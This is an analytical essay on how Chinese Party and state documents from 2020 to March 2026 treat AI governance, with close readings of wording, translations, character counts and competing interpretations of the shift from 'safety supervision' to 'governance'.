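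Item 14 and the two sentences on rules in item 13 take up about 220 of the AI Plus policy's roughly 5,000 characters, or about 4 percent. Counting a few scattered phrases, such as those on assessing risks to employment and responding to AI risks with other countries, might raise safety's share to 6 percent. Safety took up about a tenth of the report of Xi's speech. Length is a crude measure, and a programme for deploying AI will naturally be mostly about deployment, but the State Council gave safety only about as much space as open-source software.

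### What the drafters of the Recommendations took over

The drafting group had Xi's April speech, but the AI Plus opinions came out more than two weeks after the group's draft had begun to circulate. Premier Li Qiang, a deputy head of the group, also led the State Council, so the drafters presumably knew about the opinions before their release. By October they could draw on the wording of both texts.

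| Wording | Xi's speech, April | AI Plus opinions, August | Recommendations, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to lead a change in how research is done (以人工智能引领科研范式变革) | Yes | Similar idea, different words | Yes, word for word |
| The AI Plus initiative (人工智能+) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms, ethical guidelines | "Speed up formulating and improving" all four | "Improve" laws, regulations and ethical guidelines | "Improve" all four, in Xi's order |
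| Institutions and mechanisms for AI supervision (监管体制机制) | "Improve" | No | No |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI | "Build" | "Establish and improve" | No |
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI | Yes | Yes, under global cooperation | No |
| Security assessment and filing for AI | No | "Optimise" | No |
| "Inclusive and prudent", with categories and grades | No | Yes | No |

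The drafters probably worked from Xi's April speech, because the line on research and the list of four kinds of rules are both identical to his wording. A single match would prove little, since Party drafters often reuse set phrases. Xi wanted officials to speed up both writing and improving rules (加紧制定完善), but the drafters kept only "improve" (完善). This is a bigger change than swapping one word for "improve" with another, although improving a body of law can include adding to it.

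Xi mentioned the monitoring and emergency system directly after the list of rules, in the same sentence. The drafters copied the list but not the system, so they almost certainly left it out on purpose. They may have found it too detailed for a text of mostly qualitative aims, or thought that the August opinions had already dealt with it. They may also have wanted the passage on AI to be mainly about growth. The leadership is less likely to have rejected the idea, since the phrase returned in the Outline in March 2026.

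## What the October 2025 recommendations say about AI

The Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) appears only eight times in the Recommendations' 61 numbered items. Six are in item 14, on "Digital China", the Party's programme for data, computing and the online economy. The other two are in item 24, on the Belt and Road, and item 50, on national security. The Recommendations also address robots, automation and intelligent weapons without using the term. The official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), differs from the Chinese in a few places that matter for AI.

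### Item 14, sentence by sentence

The first sentence of Item 14 covers rules for data as an economic resource and a single national data market. The second covers linking the digital economy to the rest of the economy, partly through the Industrial Internet, which connects factory equipment to networks. Neither sentence mentions AI, although AI developers need both data and industrial customers.

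AI appears in the third sentence, as the leading example of "digital and intelligent technologies" (数智技术). The Recommendations call for faster innovation in these technologies, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the main inputs of an AI system. Item 10 also supports a national computing network. Item 11 promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other core technologies, which is more forceful than anything the Recommendations say about governing AI.

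The fourth sentence, by far the longest on AI, is about AI Plus. The recommendations call for officials to carry out the initiative fully (全面实施, "across the board" in the official English), use AI to change how scientists do research, and combine it with industry, culture, public wellbeing and social governance. As in the August policy, "social governance" means using AI to govern, not controlling AI. The sentence ends with the ambition to lead in the industrial application of AI and to bring it to every trade. The recommendations omit the August policy's adoption targets.

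The recommendations called for China to lead in applying AI. They did not mention AGI or building the world's most capable model, which fits what Xi had told the Politburo in April. Leaders who expect AI's benefits to come from factories and hospitals will probably think first about rules for those uses.

The fifth sentence is the only one on governing AI. Under it, officials should strengthen (加强) AI governance and improve (完善) the relevant laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms, and ethical codes. Both verbs conventionally imply building on what already exists. The sentence names no risk, agency or deadline. The sentence on AI Plus also names no agency or deadline, but AI Plus already had a coordinating body, the NDRC, and dated targets.

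In the official English translation, officials "should" promote AI but "must also" govern it. The Chinese text has no equivalent of either verb, only a series of commands, so the "must" is not evidence that governance took priority over promotion. The translators may have wanted to vary the wording.

### The four instruments of governance

Some Chinese scholars define AI governance so broadly that it includes promoting AI. *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理* (Zhang, Zeng and Liu, 2023) describes it as a process in which government, society and the market jointly advance AI research, production and application and use AI to improve human welfare. The three scholars were insiders who worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and a provincial science department. An official who reads "strengthen AI governance" in this sense could respond with measures that mainly help the industry. The list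 of four instruments narrows the meaning somewhat because all four are kinds of rules, but rules can also encourage AI development.

The English translations describe the instruments slightly differently. The table compares the official translation with CSET's and the one in *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs.

| Chinese | Official English | CSET | Geopolitechs |
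|---|---|---|---|
| 法律法规 | "laws, regulations" | "laws, regulations" | "laws, regulations" |
| 政策制度 | "policies, systems" | "policy systems" | "policy systems" |
| 应用规范 | "application standards" | "application specifications" | "application norms" |
| 伦理准则 | "ethical codes" | "ethical norms" | "ethical guidelines" |

A strict reading of "laws and regulations" excludes China's best-known AI rules, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, because they are only departmental rules. Officials often use the phrase loosely enough to include them. Amending existing laws would be enough to meet the recommendation, as with the AI Plus opinions.

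"Policies and systems" is the broadest of the four. The State Council's AI Plus opinions are a policy, and chatbot registration is a system, meaning a standing procedure. The 2024 order to build an AI safety supervision system uses the same word for "system", 制度. An official could therefore place such a system under this heading, though the sentence does not require one.

The meaning of "application norms" is less clear. The usual word for a formal technical standard is 标准, but the recommendations use 规范, which can also mean looser guidance on how to use something. The official translation, "application standards", is therefore a little too definite. The 2025 standard on generative AI services is the clearest existing example, but a ministry's guidance on AI in schools or hospitals would probably count too.

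Ethical codes, such as the 2021 ethics guidelines, are the least binding instrument. They can influence researchers and companies, but violators normally face penalties only if a law or regulator backs the code.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, sorted Chinese AI policy documents from 2017 to 2024 into four similar groups: plans and opinions, laws and regulations, standards, and statements of principle. They found that binding regulation dominated, softer constraints were weak, and policy focused on the early stages of governance, with much less on the middle and later ones. If they are right, the last two instruments in the Central Committee's list need the most work. They propose a full chain from prevention through control to safeguards afterwards. The Recommendations have no such sequence for AI.

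The list also leaves out enforcement. In a commentary on the Recommendations for the state broadcaster CGTN, Wang Rishun, a senior product manager at the Chinese AI company iFlytek, proposed a framework of three tiers. Laws at the top set the limits, standards and ethical guidelines in the middle fill in the detail, and supervisory tools at the bottom, such as algorithm registration and security assessments, check compliance. His inclusion of supervision is of some interest because his company sells large models and he spends much of the commentary asking for support for domestic AI. The Central Committee's four instruments correspond to his upper two tiers, but it did not mention the supervisory tools.

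Local officials could still put them back. In its July 2026 AI plan, the Chongqing Municipal Government aims to have a safety governance system and a supervision framework (监管框架) that are both "basically sound" by 2030. City officials evidently saw supervision as compatible with the national line. The same list of aims includes a numerical target for the core industries of the "intelligent economy", over 250 billion yuan, but the city can judge for itself whether its governance system and supervision framework are "basically sound".

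### The platform-economy sentence

The last sentence of item 14 is easy to misread as a call by the Central Committee for AI supervision. It directly follows the sentence on AI governance and opens with 完善监管 ("improve supervision"), a clause with no object. A reader looking for AI supervision may well assume that the object is AI.

The rest of the sentence rules this out, because it is about promoting the innovation and healthy development of the platform economy (online marketplaces, delivery services and similar businesses). A full stop separates it from the sentence on AI, and in Chinese a short first clause often takes its subject matter from the clause that follows. The drafters had also just used the verb 完善 for AI and listed what officials should improve, so they had no need to repeat the instruction in vaguer terms.

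The three translations differ in how well they guard against the mistake:

- The official version is the clearest: "conduct sound regulation of the platform economy to promote its innovative and healthy development".
- CSET has "Improve oversight to promote the platform economy's innovation and healthy development", which keeps the Chinese order but makes the link plain with "to".
- Geopolitechs has "Improve regulation, and promote innovation and healthy development of the platform economy". The comma and the "and" turn one task into two, and the first seems to belong to AI.

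Later official documents confirm the official reading. In December 2025 the NDRC, the market regulator and the CAC issued rules on how internet platforms set prices. China Daily's *互联网平台价格行为规则* (2025) gives their stated purpose as promoting the innovation and healthy development of the platform economy, a phrase also used in the Recommendations, and lists a regular mechanism for supervising platform prices among their aims. Hangzhou's market regulator quotes the same phrase as a basis for the city's draft five-year plan for platforms, which had revenue of more than 1.24 trillion yuan there in 2025.

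Platforms use AI to rank products, set prices and assign deliveries, so stricter supervision of platforms would affect some AI systems as a side effect. It would not apply to model developers that run no platform.

The Recommendations use the word 监管 ("supervision") about a dozen times, for finance, pension funds, public hospitals, cultural heritage and military projects, among other things, but never for AI in general. The closest use is in item 8, on the industries of the future. Item 45 mentions a "supervision system" (监管制度) for stationary sources of pollution, the same phrase as in the 2024 order on AI, so such a system was not too detailed for a text of this kind.

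### Counting the characters

Character counts give a rough measure of the balance within item 14. The count below covers only the Chinese characters in the three sentences that name AI, not punctuation or the plus sign in 人工智能+. It also excludes the item's heading and the sentences on data, the Industrial Internet and platforms.

| Sentence | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and the supply of computing power, algorithms and data | 37 | 27% |
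| AI Plus and industrial application | 71 | 52% |
| Governance | 28 | 21% |
| Total | 136 | 100% |

Governance thus takes up about a fifth of the AI text. The share is similar when counted by commands (two of the ten in the three sentences) or by words in the official English (19 of 108, or 18 percent). It changes more depending on which text is included. Governance makes up 12 percent of the whole item, which has 229 characters with its heading, and the share would be 29 percent if the 17 characters on platforms were mistaken for AI policy.

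Governance's share, a fifth, is higher than the tenth or so given to risk in the report of Xi's April speech and the 4 percent given to safety and rules in the AI Plus opinions. Much of the difference is probably because the drafters condensed the whole AI Plus policy into one sentence, while the list of rules was already short. The higher share therefore doesn't show that governance had become two to five times as important.

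Length also doesn't measure the strength of an order. The Third Plenum's instruction to establish an AI safety supervision system has only 12 characters, less than half the length of the 2025 governance sentence, yet it is more specific about what officials must create. The character count also doesn't indicate how much money or staff either task will get, or whether officials will use "governance" to restrain AI or to promote it. It does show that deployment was the main subject of the passage, but that is also clear from reading it.

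### AI as a field of national security

Item 50 is the only item that explicitly links AI with security. It calls for more national security capacity in ten emerging fields, listed in this order: cyberspace, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear energy, outer space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace.

The list mixes different kinds of security. In biology and nuclear energy, the state has to prevent accidents and misuse, while in the deep sea and polar regions it mainly wants to protect its access and interests. AI could belong to either group, since "capacity" might mean the ability to detect dangerous models, defend Chinese systems against attack, or keep up with foreign rivals. The item also puts political security first, which suggests that the security work would cover AI's effect on public opinion.

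Item 50 is therefore evidence that the leadership still saw AI as a security matter in October 2025, but weaker evidence that it was concerned about the safety of AI systems themselves. The sentence is an instruction to officials to build up the state's abilities, and it places no duty on developers. Item 51, on public safety, has more concrete tasks, such as early warning of natural disasters and a shift towards preventing accidents, but it does not mention AI.

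Item 12, on science and industry, briefly calls for stronger rule of law, ethics, integrity and 安全 in science and technology. The official translators and CSET translated 安全 as "security", while Geopolitechs translated it as "safety". The line covers all research, so it would apply to AI laboratories, but it contains no measures. The items on culture call for managing online content and protecting minors on the internet, both of which affect chatbots, but they don't mention generative AI.

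### Robots, jobs, weapons and diplomacy

Item 8 comes closest to ordering the supervision of a kind of AI. Its list of industries of the future includes "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), or AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The official English translation is "embodied artificial intelligence (AI)". Under the item, officials should explore market supervision rules (市场监管规则) and find new supervision methods (创新监管方式) for these industries, which also include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces.

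The purpose is growth, since the same sentence tells officials to turn the six technologies into new sources of economic growth and lists supervision rules alongside business models and typical uses. The promise of risk-sharing later in the paragraph is about investors' money, since it appears with venture capital and funding. New methods of supervision could still make robots safer, and companies may prefer clear rules to none. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* thinks outsiders underrate law as part of Chinese innovation policy, and points to the prominence of regulation in the finished plan's chapter on emerging industries. This is a good reason not to assume that all supervision slows innovation, and it also means that 监管 (supervision) in item 8 cannot be read as the safety supervision ordered in 2024.

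Employment is the only area in which the Recommendations call for monitoring linked to new technology. Item 37 calls for better assessment, monitoring and early warning of effects on employment, and for a comprehensive response to changes abroad and to new technologies. AI is presumably the main technology meant, although the item does not name it. The wording resembles Xi's April proposal for technology monitoring and early warning of risks, but it covers only employment. This monitoring may have been easier to include because unemployment is a familiar political danger for the Party and officials already collect data on it.

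In the military chapter, item 53 calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of the means to counter them, within an "intelligent military system". Item 55 adds that civilian technology and new combat capabilities should advance each other. Neither item mentions human control over weapons or any limit on their use, and the chapter has no counterpart to the governance sentence in item 14. Such limits are unlikely to appear in a plan for building up armed forces, so their absence is weak evidence of Chinese policy on them.

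The remaining mention of AI by name, in item 24, concerns foreign economic policy. The item lists AI second among six fields for new cooperation with Belt and Road countries, between green development and the digital economy. The list also includes tourism and farming. The item contains nothing on shared safety rules.

### The communique and Xi's explanation

The plenum's first public document, the CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fourth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2025), does not mention AI, although the Central Committee had discussed it. The closest references are calls to advance the Digital China Initiative and to apply "smart technologies" in the armed forces. In other fields, the communique does call for supervision, including strict oversight of workplace safety and supervision of food and drugs along the whole supply chain.

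Xi did not name AI either when he presented the draft to the plenum. He mentioned Digital China once, in a list of technology measures, and picked out seven issues for comment, from growth targets to Party leadership. His one warning about new technology was economic. He told officials to be realistic about local resources when they promote advanced industries, and to "refrain from rushing headlong into new initiatives". That warning could apply to a province with half-empty data centres, but it does not address the safety of AI models.

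Both documents follow the headings of the Recommendations, and the heading of item 14 is about Digital China, so they are not detailed enough to mention AI. Their omission of AI governance therefore does not show that the leadership thought it unimportant. They also omit AI deployment, which the leadership clearly cared about.

The first official account of the AI passage came at a press conference on 24 October, four days before the full text was released. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *"15th Five-Year Plan" Recommendations Clarify Priorities* (2025) reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, described China's progress, including more than 4,500 AI companies by the end of 2024, and then listed four areas of work: basic research and chips, AI Plus, governance, and international cooperation. On governance, he repeated the four instruments and said they should produce a "sound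 and comprehensive governance system". This is slightly more ambitious than the Recommendations, which do not describe the result. He also went further on international cooperation, speaking of a global governance framework to deal with shared challenges. The article's account of his remarks does not mention supervision or any particular risk.

### How analysts and officials judged the balance

Foreign analysts mostly described the AI passages as a programme for growth and independence. Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025) identifies technological self-reliance as the plenum's priority. According to an analysis in *China Leadership Monitor*, many of the measures in the Recommendations were existing policy, and their prominence was a sign that the leadership would stay on course despite the difficulties. AI Plus and the four instruments were also already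 familiar, and the main change was the prominence the Central Committee gave them. It put AI Plus at the centre of Digital China and governance directly after it, as a supporting task.

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati calls the leadership's attitude an "all-in embrace" and its mindset "techno-solutionist". In her view, the Party treats AI as a remedy for problems as varied as population ageing, weak consumption, crime and climate change. She argues that the AI Plus targets are aspirational and serve mainly to signal to officials and companies where Beijing wants them to direct their efforts. If so, the lack of comparable targets for governance matters, because ambitious officials have a much clearer idea of what counts as success in deployment than in governance.

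Arcesati mostly doubts whether the push for AI will succeed. She mentions lost jobs, data centres' demand for electricity and water, local governments short of cash, and AI companies that struggle to make a profit. She would judge success more by productivity per worker than by the number of robots installed. Her commentary supports the view that the leadership was enthusiastic about AI, but because she does not weigh deployment against safety supervision, it is not enough to determine whether the leadership neglected control.

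Chinese officials describe development and security as supporting each other rather than competing. The last of the six principles in item 5 is "ensuring both development and security". Under this principle, officials should consolidate security in the course of development, pursue development in a secure environment, and prepare for the worst. Xi told the plenum that security is a prerequisite for development and that development guarantees security. Party publications then spread the message. A *People's Daily* commentary with the principle as its title is included in a collection of study materials from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA, 2025).

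This makes some sense, since a serious accident with a medical or driving system could set back adoption for years, and a country without its own chips and models has less control over the AI it uses. The principle is less helpful when the aims conflict, for example when a thorough safety test would delay a product that a city needs for its adoption target. Item 5 has no rule for such cases. The study guide to the 2024 Resolution went further, telling officials that development must not sacrifice safety. Xi came closest to admitting the problem when he said growing uncertainty would make it "much harder" to ensure both, but he was talking about the economy and national security as a whole.

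In the months after the plenum, officials promoted the passage's call for AI Plus more than its call for governance. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025) opens by quoting the Central Committee on AI Plus and stops just before the sentence on governance, though this is natural for an article about AI Plus. The leadership itself continued to mention both. At the annual economic work conference in December 2025, it called for officials to "deepen and expand" AI Plus and to improve (完善) AI governance, according to China Electronics News (2026).

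## The Third and Fourth Plenum texts compared

The same Central Committee adopted the Resolution and the Recommendations fifteen months apart, and the two texts have almost the same number of items, 60 and 61. The Recommendations mention AI twice as often but omit the Resolution's order to build a supervision system for it.

| | Resolution, July 2024 | Recommendations, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
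| Mentions of AI (人工智能) | Four, in four items | Eight, in three items |
| Main wording on control | "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度) | "AI governance" (人工智能治理), with laws, policies, application norms and ethical codes |
| Verb | Establish (建立) | Strengthen (加强) and improve (完善) |
| Chapter | National security, under public safety | Science and technology, under Digital China |
| AI in the security chapter | A public hazard that needs supervision | One of ten fields for national security capacity |
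| Generative AI | Improve the mechanisms for developing and managing it | No mention |
| Use of AI across the economy | No programme for AI by name | Full implementation of AI Plus |
| Agency for AI governance | None | None |
| Deadline | 1 October 2029, as for every task in the text | None, though the plan period ends in 2030 |

Attention to AI increased less than the doubling in mentions suggests, because most of the mentions in the Recommendations are in a single item. The larger change is in the balance between controlling AI and promoting it. Three of the Resolution's four passages on AI involve some form of control: a governance system for strategic industries, the management of generative AI, and safety supervision. Only two of the eight mentions in the Recommendations do, and most of the others are about supplying or using the technology.

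The 2025 sentence on governance resembles item 8 of the Resolution, on strategic industries, more than item 51. Item 8 and the 2025 sentence both use the noun 治理 and the verb 完善, and both appear in chapters about growth. But item 8 makes growth the purpose of governance, while the 2025 sentence states no purpose and adds ethical codes. The drafters therefore tied AI governance slightly less closely to industrial policy, but also dropped the separate order on safety.

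### What happened to the other hazards

The missing order looks less striking next to the rest of item 51. In 2024, the item covered five hazards besides disasters and emergencies, and the Recommendations cut back the wording on all five.

| Hazard | Resolution, item 51 | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace accidents | Improve the mechanisms for correcting risks and tracing liability | Strengthen work on workplace safety (item 51) |
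| Food and drugs | Improve the responsibility system | Strengthen work on food and drug safety (item 51) |
| Biological risks | Improve the system for supervision, early warning, prevention and control | Build national security capacity (item 50) |
| Cybersecurity | Strengthen the institutional system | Build national security capacity (item 50); deepen "comprehensive governance" (item 51) |
| AI | Establish a safety supervision system | Build national security capacity (item 50); strengthen governance (item 14) |

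Biological risk is the closest parallel to AI. In 2024 its clause came two places before the one on AI and also contained the word 监管 ("supervision"). The 2025 text drops that word and puts biological risk in the same list of ten security fields as AI. The wording on data security changed similarly. Item 9 of the Resolution called for stronger capabilities to govern and supervise it (治理监管能力), but the 2025 list includes data without mentioning supervision. The leadership is unlikely to have stopped wanting officials to supervise laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so the same change of wording is weak evidence that it stopped wanting supervision of AI.

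The public safety item doubled in length, from about 130 Chinese characters to about 260, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the cuts to the text on AI. Much of the added text is about policing, fraud, drugs and juvenile crime.

The 2024 text used the verb 健全 ("improve") for biological safety, which implies that a system already existed, so officials could go on running it whatever the next text contained. The AI system still had to be built, so leaving out the order to build it probably reduces attention to it more than if the order had been to improve an existing system.

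The Recommendations also keep some supervision tasks from the 2024 Resolution. The Resolution told officials to implement a supervision system for stationary sources of pollution, based on emissions permits. The Recommendations repeat this almost word for word and add "speed up" (加快). For online platforms, the Resolution called for a better system of routine supervision (常态化监管制度), which the Recommendations shorten to "improve supervision" (完善监管). The instruction on AI could have been shortened in the same way without losing the word "supervision".

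The Recommendations drop the Third Plenum's clause on generative AI but keep most of the passage around it. Item 34 repeats word for word the preceding call to manage news and online opinion together, and item 35 includes the protection of minors online, which followed the clause. The omission therefore probably does not reflect a loss of interest in controlling online content. The drafters may have thought that the new sentence on AI governance covered chatbots, or that the CAC's registration system was working well enough without a further order.

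### The 2020 recommendations as a baseline

Reform decisions and plan recommendations have different purposes, so it is fairer to compare the 2025 text with the previous plan recommendations. The CPC Central Committee (2020) adopted those in October 2020 for the fourteenth plan, which covered 2021 to 2025. AI appears in them twice. Item 7 lists it first among eight frontier fields for major national science projects, ahead of quantum information and chips. Item 12 calls for combining the internet, big data and AI with every industry.

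Neither passage is about governing AI. The closest the 2020 recommendations come is in two general instructions, to improve the ethics system for science and technology and to apply "inclusive and prudent supervision" (包容审慎监管) to new industries and forms of business. Their security chapter calls for protecting "new-type fields" (新型领域) without listing any.

AI governance went from no mention in the 2020 text to its own sentence, with four kinds of rules, in the October 2025 recommendations, which also name AI as a field of national security. Some increase was to be expected, because ChatGPT came out two years after the 2020 text and made AI a much bigger subject for governments. Coverage of AI deployment also grew, from a clause about combining technologies with industry to a national programme. The comparison cannot show that governance was still gaining prominence by October 2025, because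 AI supervision had already entered a plenum text in July 2024.

The 2020 text also shows that brief wording does not necessarily mean weak rules will follow. On data, it called for basic systems and standards, then added only an instruction to "safeguard national data security and strengthen the protection of personal information" (保障国家数据安全，加强个人信息保护). It named no agency or date. China passed a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law in the summer of 2021. Both were already in draft when the plenum met, so the plenum did not start the process.

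The use of 监管 (supervision) in the three security chapters is more surprising. The word occurs three times in the 2020 chapter, for national security reviews, nuclear safety and workplace safety. It occurs twice in the 2024 chapter, for biological risks and AI, and not at all in the 2025 one. The 2025 chapter puts nuclear safety in the same list as AI, without the 2020 order to "strengthen" its supervision, but this does not mean that China has stopped supervising its reactors.

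The 2025 recommendations seem to rewrite the whole chapter around the state's "capacity" and "governance". They drop the supervision clauses for AI and several other fields, which makes a decision aimed specifically at AI less likely. The type of document doesn't fully explain the change, because the 2020 recommendations are the same type and do contain the word "supervision".

### From 管得住 to 管得好

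A general formula about the economy also changed between the two plenums. The Resolution's chapter on the market economy calls for a market that is both 放得活 ("freed up enough to be lively") and 管得住 ("kept under control"). Item 5 of the Recommendations replaces 管得住 with 管得好 ("managed well"). Both phrases use the verb 管, to manage or control, but the final character changes from 住, which means that the control holds, to 好, which means that it is done well.

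Mention of AI supervision disappeared at about the same time as a phrase about firm control, which could be read as a softer line on AI. The translators evidently saw no difference that foreign readers needed to know about, since the 2024 English translation and the CPC Central Committee's 2025 English version both use "effective regulation".

More fundamentally, the new formula is weak evidence about AI because it concerns markets. In the 2024 text, the surrounding sentence is about keeping order in the market and correcting its failures. In the 2025 text, the formula is part of a principle on combining an efficient market with a well-functioning government. Neither passage mentions AI or technology.

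The same Recommendations call for tighter financial regulation "across the board" and stronger enforcement against monopolies, so the drafters did not apply a lighter touch everywhere. "Managed well" could be the more demanding standard, because a regulator can keep an industry firmly under control and still manage it badly. Any leniency toward new industries would not be new either, since the leadership had already put it in writing in 2020 with the phrase about inclusive and prudent supervision.

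### Three readings of the difference

The Recommendations can be read as absorbing AI supervision into development policy, first because the governance sentence follows the one on AI Plus, in a chapter whose aims are technological self-reliance and "new quality productive forces". Officials who work from that chapter will expect their superiors to judge them mainly on research and industry. The drafters also had no general objection to ordering new safety systems. Item 41 calls for a safety management system covering the whole life of a building (建立房屋全生命周期安全管理制度), in a phrase with almost the same structure as the 2024 order on AI. Item 40 also calls for officials to "establish and improve" a system of basic funeral services.

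The argument based on where governance appears in the text is weaker than it looks, because the drafters put nearly everything on AI, including governance, into one item. Also, unlike item 8 in 2024, the 2025 sentence does not make growth the purpose of governance.

The absence of 监管 (supervision) from item 14 is harder to explain. The rewriting of the security chapter cannot account for it, because the drafters used the word for platforms immediately after the sentence on AI. Xi had also used it for AI in April, in the speech from which they probably took the list of four kinds of rules. Their choice of the vaguer 治理 (governance) is the best textual evidence for absorption, though it is a single word, and 治理 can include supervision.

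Someone who reads only the two sets of plan recommendations would probably conclude that governance became more prominent. The 2025 sentence also covers more than the 2024 order for safety supervision, because laws, policies, norms and ethical codes can also deal with jobs, copyright, discrimination and the treatment of users. A law from the NPC would bind companies more firmly than most systems that a ministry could set up by itself. Item 49 of the Recommendations also calls for implementing a responsibility system for national security (国家安全责任制). Now that AI is a named security field, officials may have to answer for failures in it.

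The October 2025 text covers more of AI governance than the July 2024 text but requires less. The 2024 text required someone to create a supervision system, though it was unclear who. An official could satisfy the new sentence in the 2025 text by revising a code of ethics. AI's place on the 2025 security list is also a smaller advance than it seems, since AI was already in the security chapter in 2024 and now shares one sentence with nine other fields. Even the general emphasis on security did not clearly increase. "Coordinating development and security" became one of the plan's six principles in 2025, but in 2020 it had been in the heading of the security chapter. Governance became more prominent between 2020 and 2025, but the texts do not show an increase between 2024 and 2025.

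The type of document explains the difference. The Third Plenum adopted a programme of reform, and item 4 of the Resolution makes "institutional building" the main task, so the text orders that systems be established. Recommendations leave much of the substance to the plan. In the introduction to its translation of the 2020 text, CSET notes that numerical targets were already customarily left to the plan.

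The Recommendations also build on the Resolution. Item 4 requires officials to apply the guiding principles of all this Central Committee's plenums, including the Third, and one of the seven objectives for 2030 is "fresh breakthroughs" in reform. The Resolution's order to build an AI safety supervision system therefore still stands, and the drafters did not need to repeat it. The treatment of biology, food and workplace safety fits this account well.

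The 2025 recommendations repeat the order on pollution, with added urgency, and the 2020 recommendations use the word 监管 in the security chapter and order new systems for data. Recommendations can therefore contain such orders when the leadership wants to press them. The wording on AI had also softened by April 2025, in a speech that was neither a reform decision nor a plan. Anyone who holds this view can answer any gap in later policy by saying that October 2029 has not yet come.

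On the wording alone, the type of document probably explains most of the change from "establish a system" to "strengthen governance", but it does not explain the choice of "governance" over "supervision" in item 14, which fits absorption better. Neither point shows that the leadership had become less worried about AI.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations about the Outline of March 2026 and the laws and institutions that come after it.

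| Reading | Later plans | Laws | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development policy absorbed supervision | AI safety appears as a condition for the success of AI Plus, and only adoption has targets | Laws mainly promote the industry and contain few penalties for developers | Economic ministries lead, and the CAC makes registration simpler |
| Governance gained ground | The plan names particular AI risks and sets tasks for them in both the technology and security chapters | A law puts binding duties on developers and covers dangers beyond illegal content | An authority gains the power to test models and stop a release |
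| The type of document explains the difference | The plan restores details that the Recommendations left out, for biology and data as well as AI | Laws or regulations set up a supervision system by October 2029, perhaps only just in time | The government assigns the system to named bodies and reports the 2024 task as complete |

Some likely events are consistent with all three. The NDRC would coordinate AI Plus in any case, and another sentence about improving AI governance would not help distinguish among the three. New technical standards would also be ambiguous, because they could be the first parts of a supervision system or a substitute for one, depending on whether a regulator has to enforce them.

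Comparing AI with biological safety and data would give a clearer test. If the plan restored the word "supervision" for biological safety and data but not for AI, the type of document would no longer explain the omission well, and absorption would look more likely. If the plan restored the word for all three, the omission in October 2025 would look like ordinary shortening.

A law's content matters more than its title. A general AI law could consist mostly of support for computing power and data, while an amendment to an existing law could let a regulator inspect models and fine their developers. The amendment would be better evidence that supervision had become stronger.

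The explanation based on document type can be tested, but it will take the longest. Item 4 of the Resolution also requires that major reforms have a legal basis and that officials turn the results into law "in a timely manner". A supervision system that met this standard would produce drafts, consultations and assignments of responsibility well before the deadline. If none had appeared by, for example, 2028, it would be hard to argue that the 2024 order was being carried out on schedule.

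## AI safety in the March 2026 five-year plan

The October 2025 sentence on governing AI has 28 Chinese characters. The Outline expands it to two sentences with 115 characters, covering law and ethics, algorithm filing, security assessment, liability, risk management and emergencies. The sentence just before these two also restores the term "safety supervision" (安全监管), but applies it to "new technologies and new forms of business", not to AI by name.

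These provisions are in chapter 14, the last of three chapters on Digital China. EUCLERA translates its title as "Building of a Healthy and Well-Organized Development Ecosystem". The chapter opens by calling on officials to balance promoting development with regulating it, and to strengthen AI governance to create a "beneficial, safe and fair" environment for development (有益、安全、公平的发展环境). The Recommendations stated no purpose for AI governance, whereas the Outline says it should serve development, with safety as one of the conditions.

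### What the Outline requires

Section 2 of the chapter is titled 完善科学有效监管机制 ("improve scientific and effective supervision mechanisms"). The table shows its main provisions on AI and other new technologies.

| Subject | Chinese | Task for officials |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies and forms of business | 健全新技术新业态安全监管框架 | Improve the safety supervision framework |
| AI rules | 完善人工智能领域法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则 | Improve laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms, and ethical codes |
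| Checks on AI services | 健全算法备案、透明度管理、安全评估等制度 | Improve algorithm filing, transparency management, security assessment and similar systems |
| Ownership and liability | 探索建立……权责认定规则 | Explore rules on who owns AI output and on the rights and duties of developers, operators and users |
| Risk management | 推动建立人工智能全生命周期风险管理制度 | Promote the establishment of a risk management system for the whole life cycle of AI |
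| Monitoring and emergencies | 健全覆盖安全监测、风险预警、应急响应的风险防控体系 | Improve a system of risk prevention and control that covers safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

The list of four kinds of AI rules is word for word the same as in October and does not promise a general AI law. The Outline is more definite about legislation elsewhere. Chapter 5 calls for laws on biopharmaceuticals, intelligent driving and the low-altitude economy (drones and air taxis), and chapter 58, on the rule of law, singles out finance and public tenders for faster lawmaking. Intelligent driving is therefore the clearest case of the leadership asking for legislation on an AI application.

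Algorithm filing and security assessment already existed, mainly as the CAC's registration process. The August AI Plus opinions had told officials to "optimise" (优化) both, which could have meant simplifying them. The Outline instead uses "improve" (健全), which suggests filling gaps and gives less encouragement to companies hoping for a lighter process. The Outline does not explain "transparency management", which could mean telling regulators how an algorithm works or telling users that content is machine-generated.

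The clause on ownership and liability has no counterpart in the Recommendations. It matters for safety because developers have a reason to test their models, even without inspections, if they may have to pay for the damage those models cause. But officials need only "explore" such rules, which is among the weakest commitments Party drafters use.

The risk management system could turn out to be the most important item in the table. A "whole life cycle" normally includes design, training, release, use and withdrawal, although the drafters did not list the stages. China's existing registration process concentrates on the period just before launch. A system that covered the whole life cycle would also apply to training and to faults that appear after millions of people have begun to use a model.

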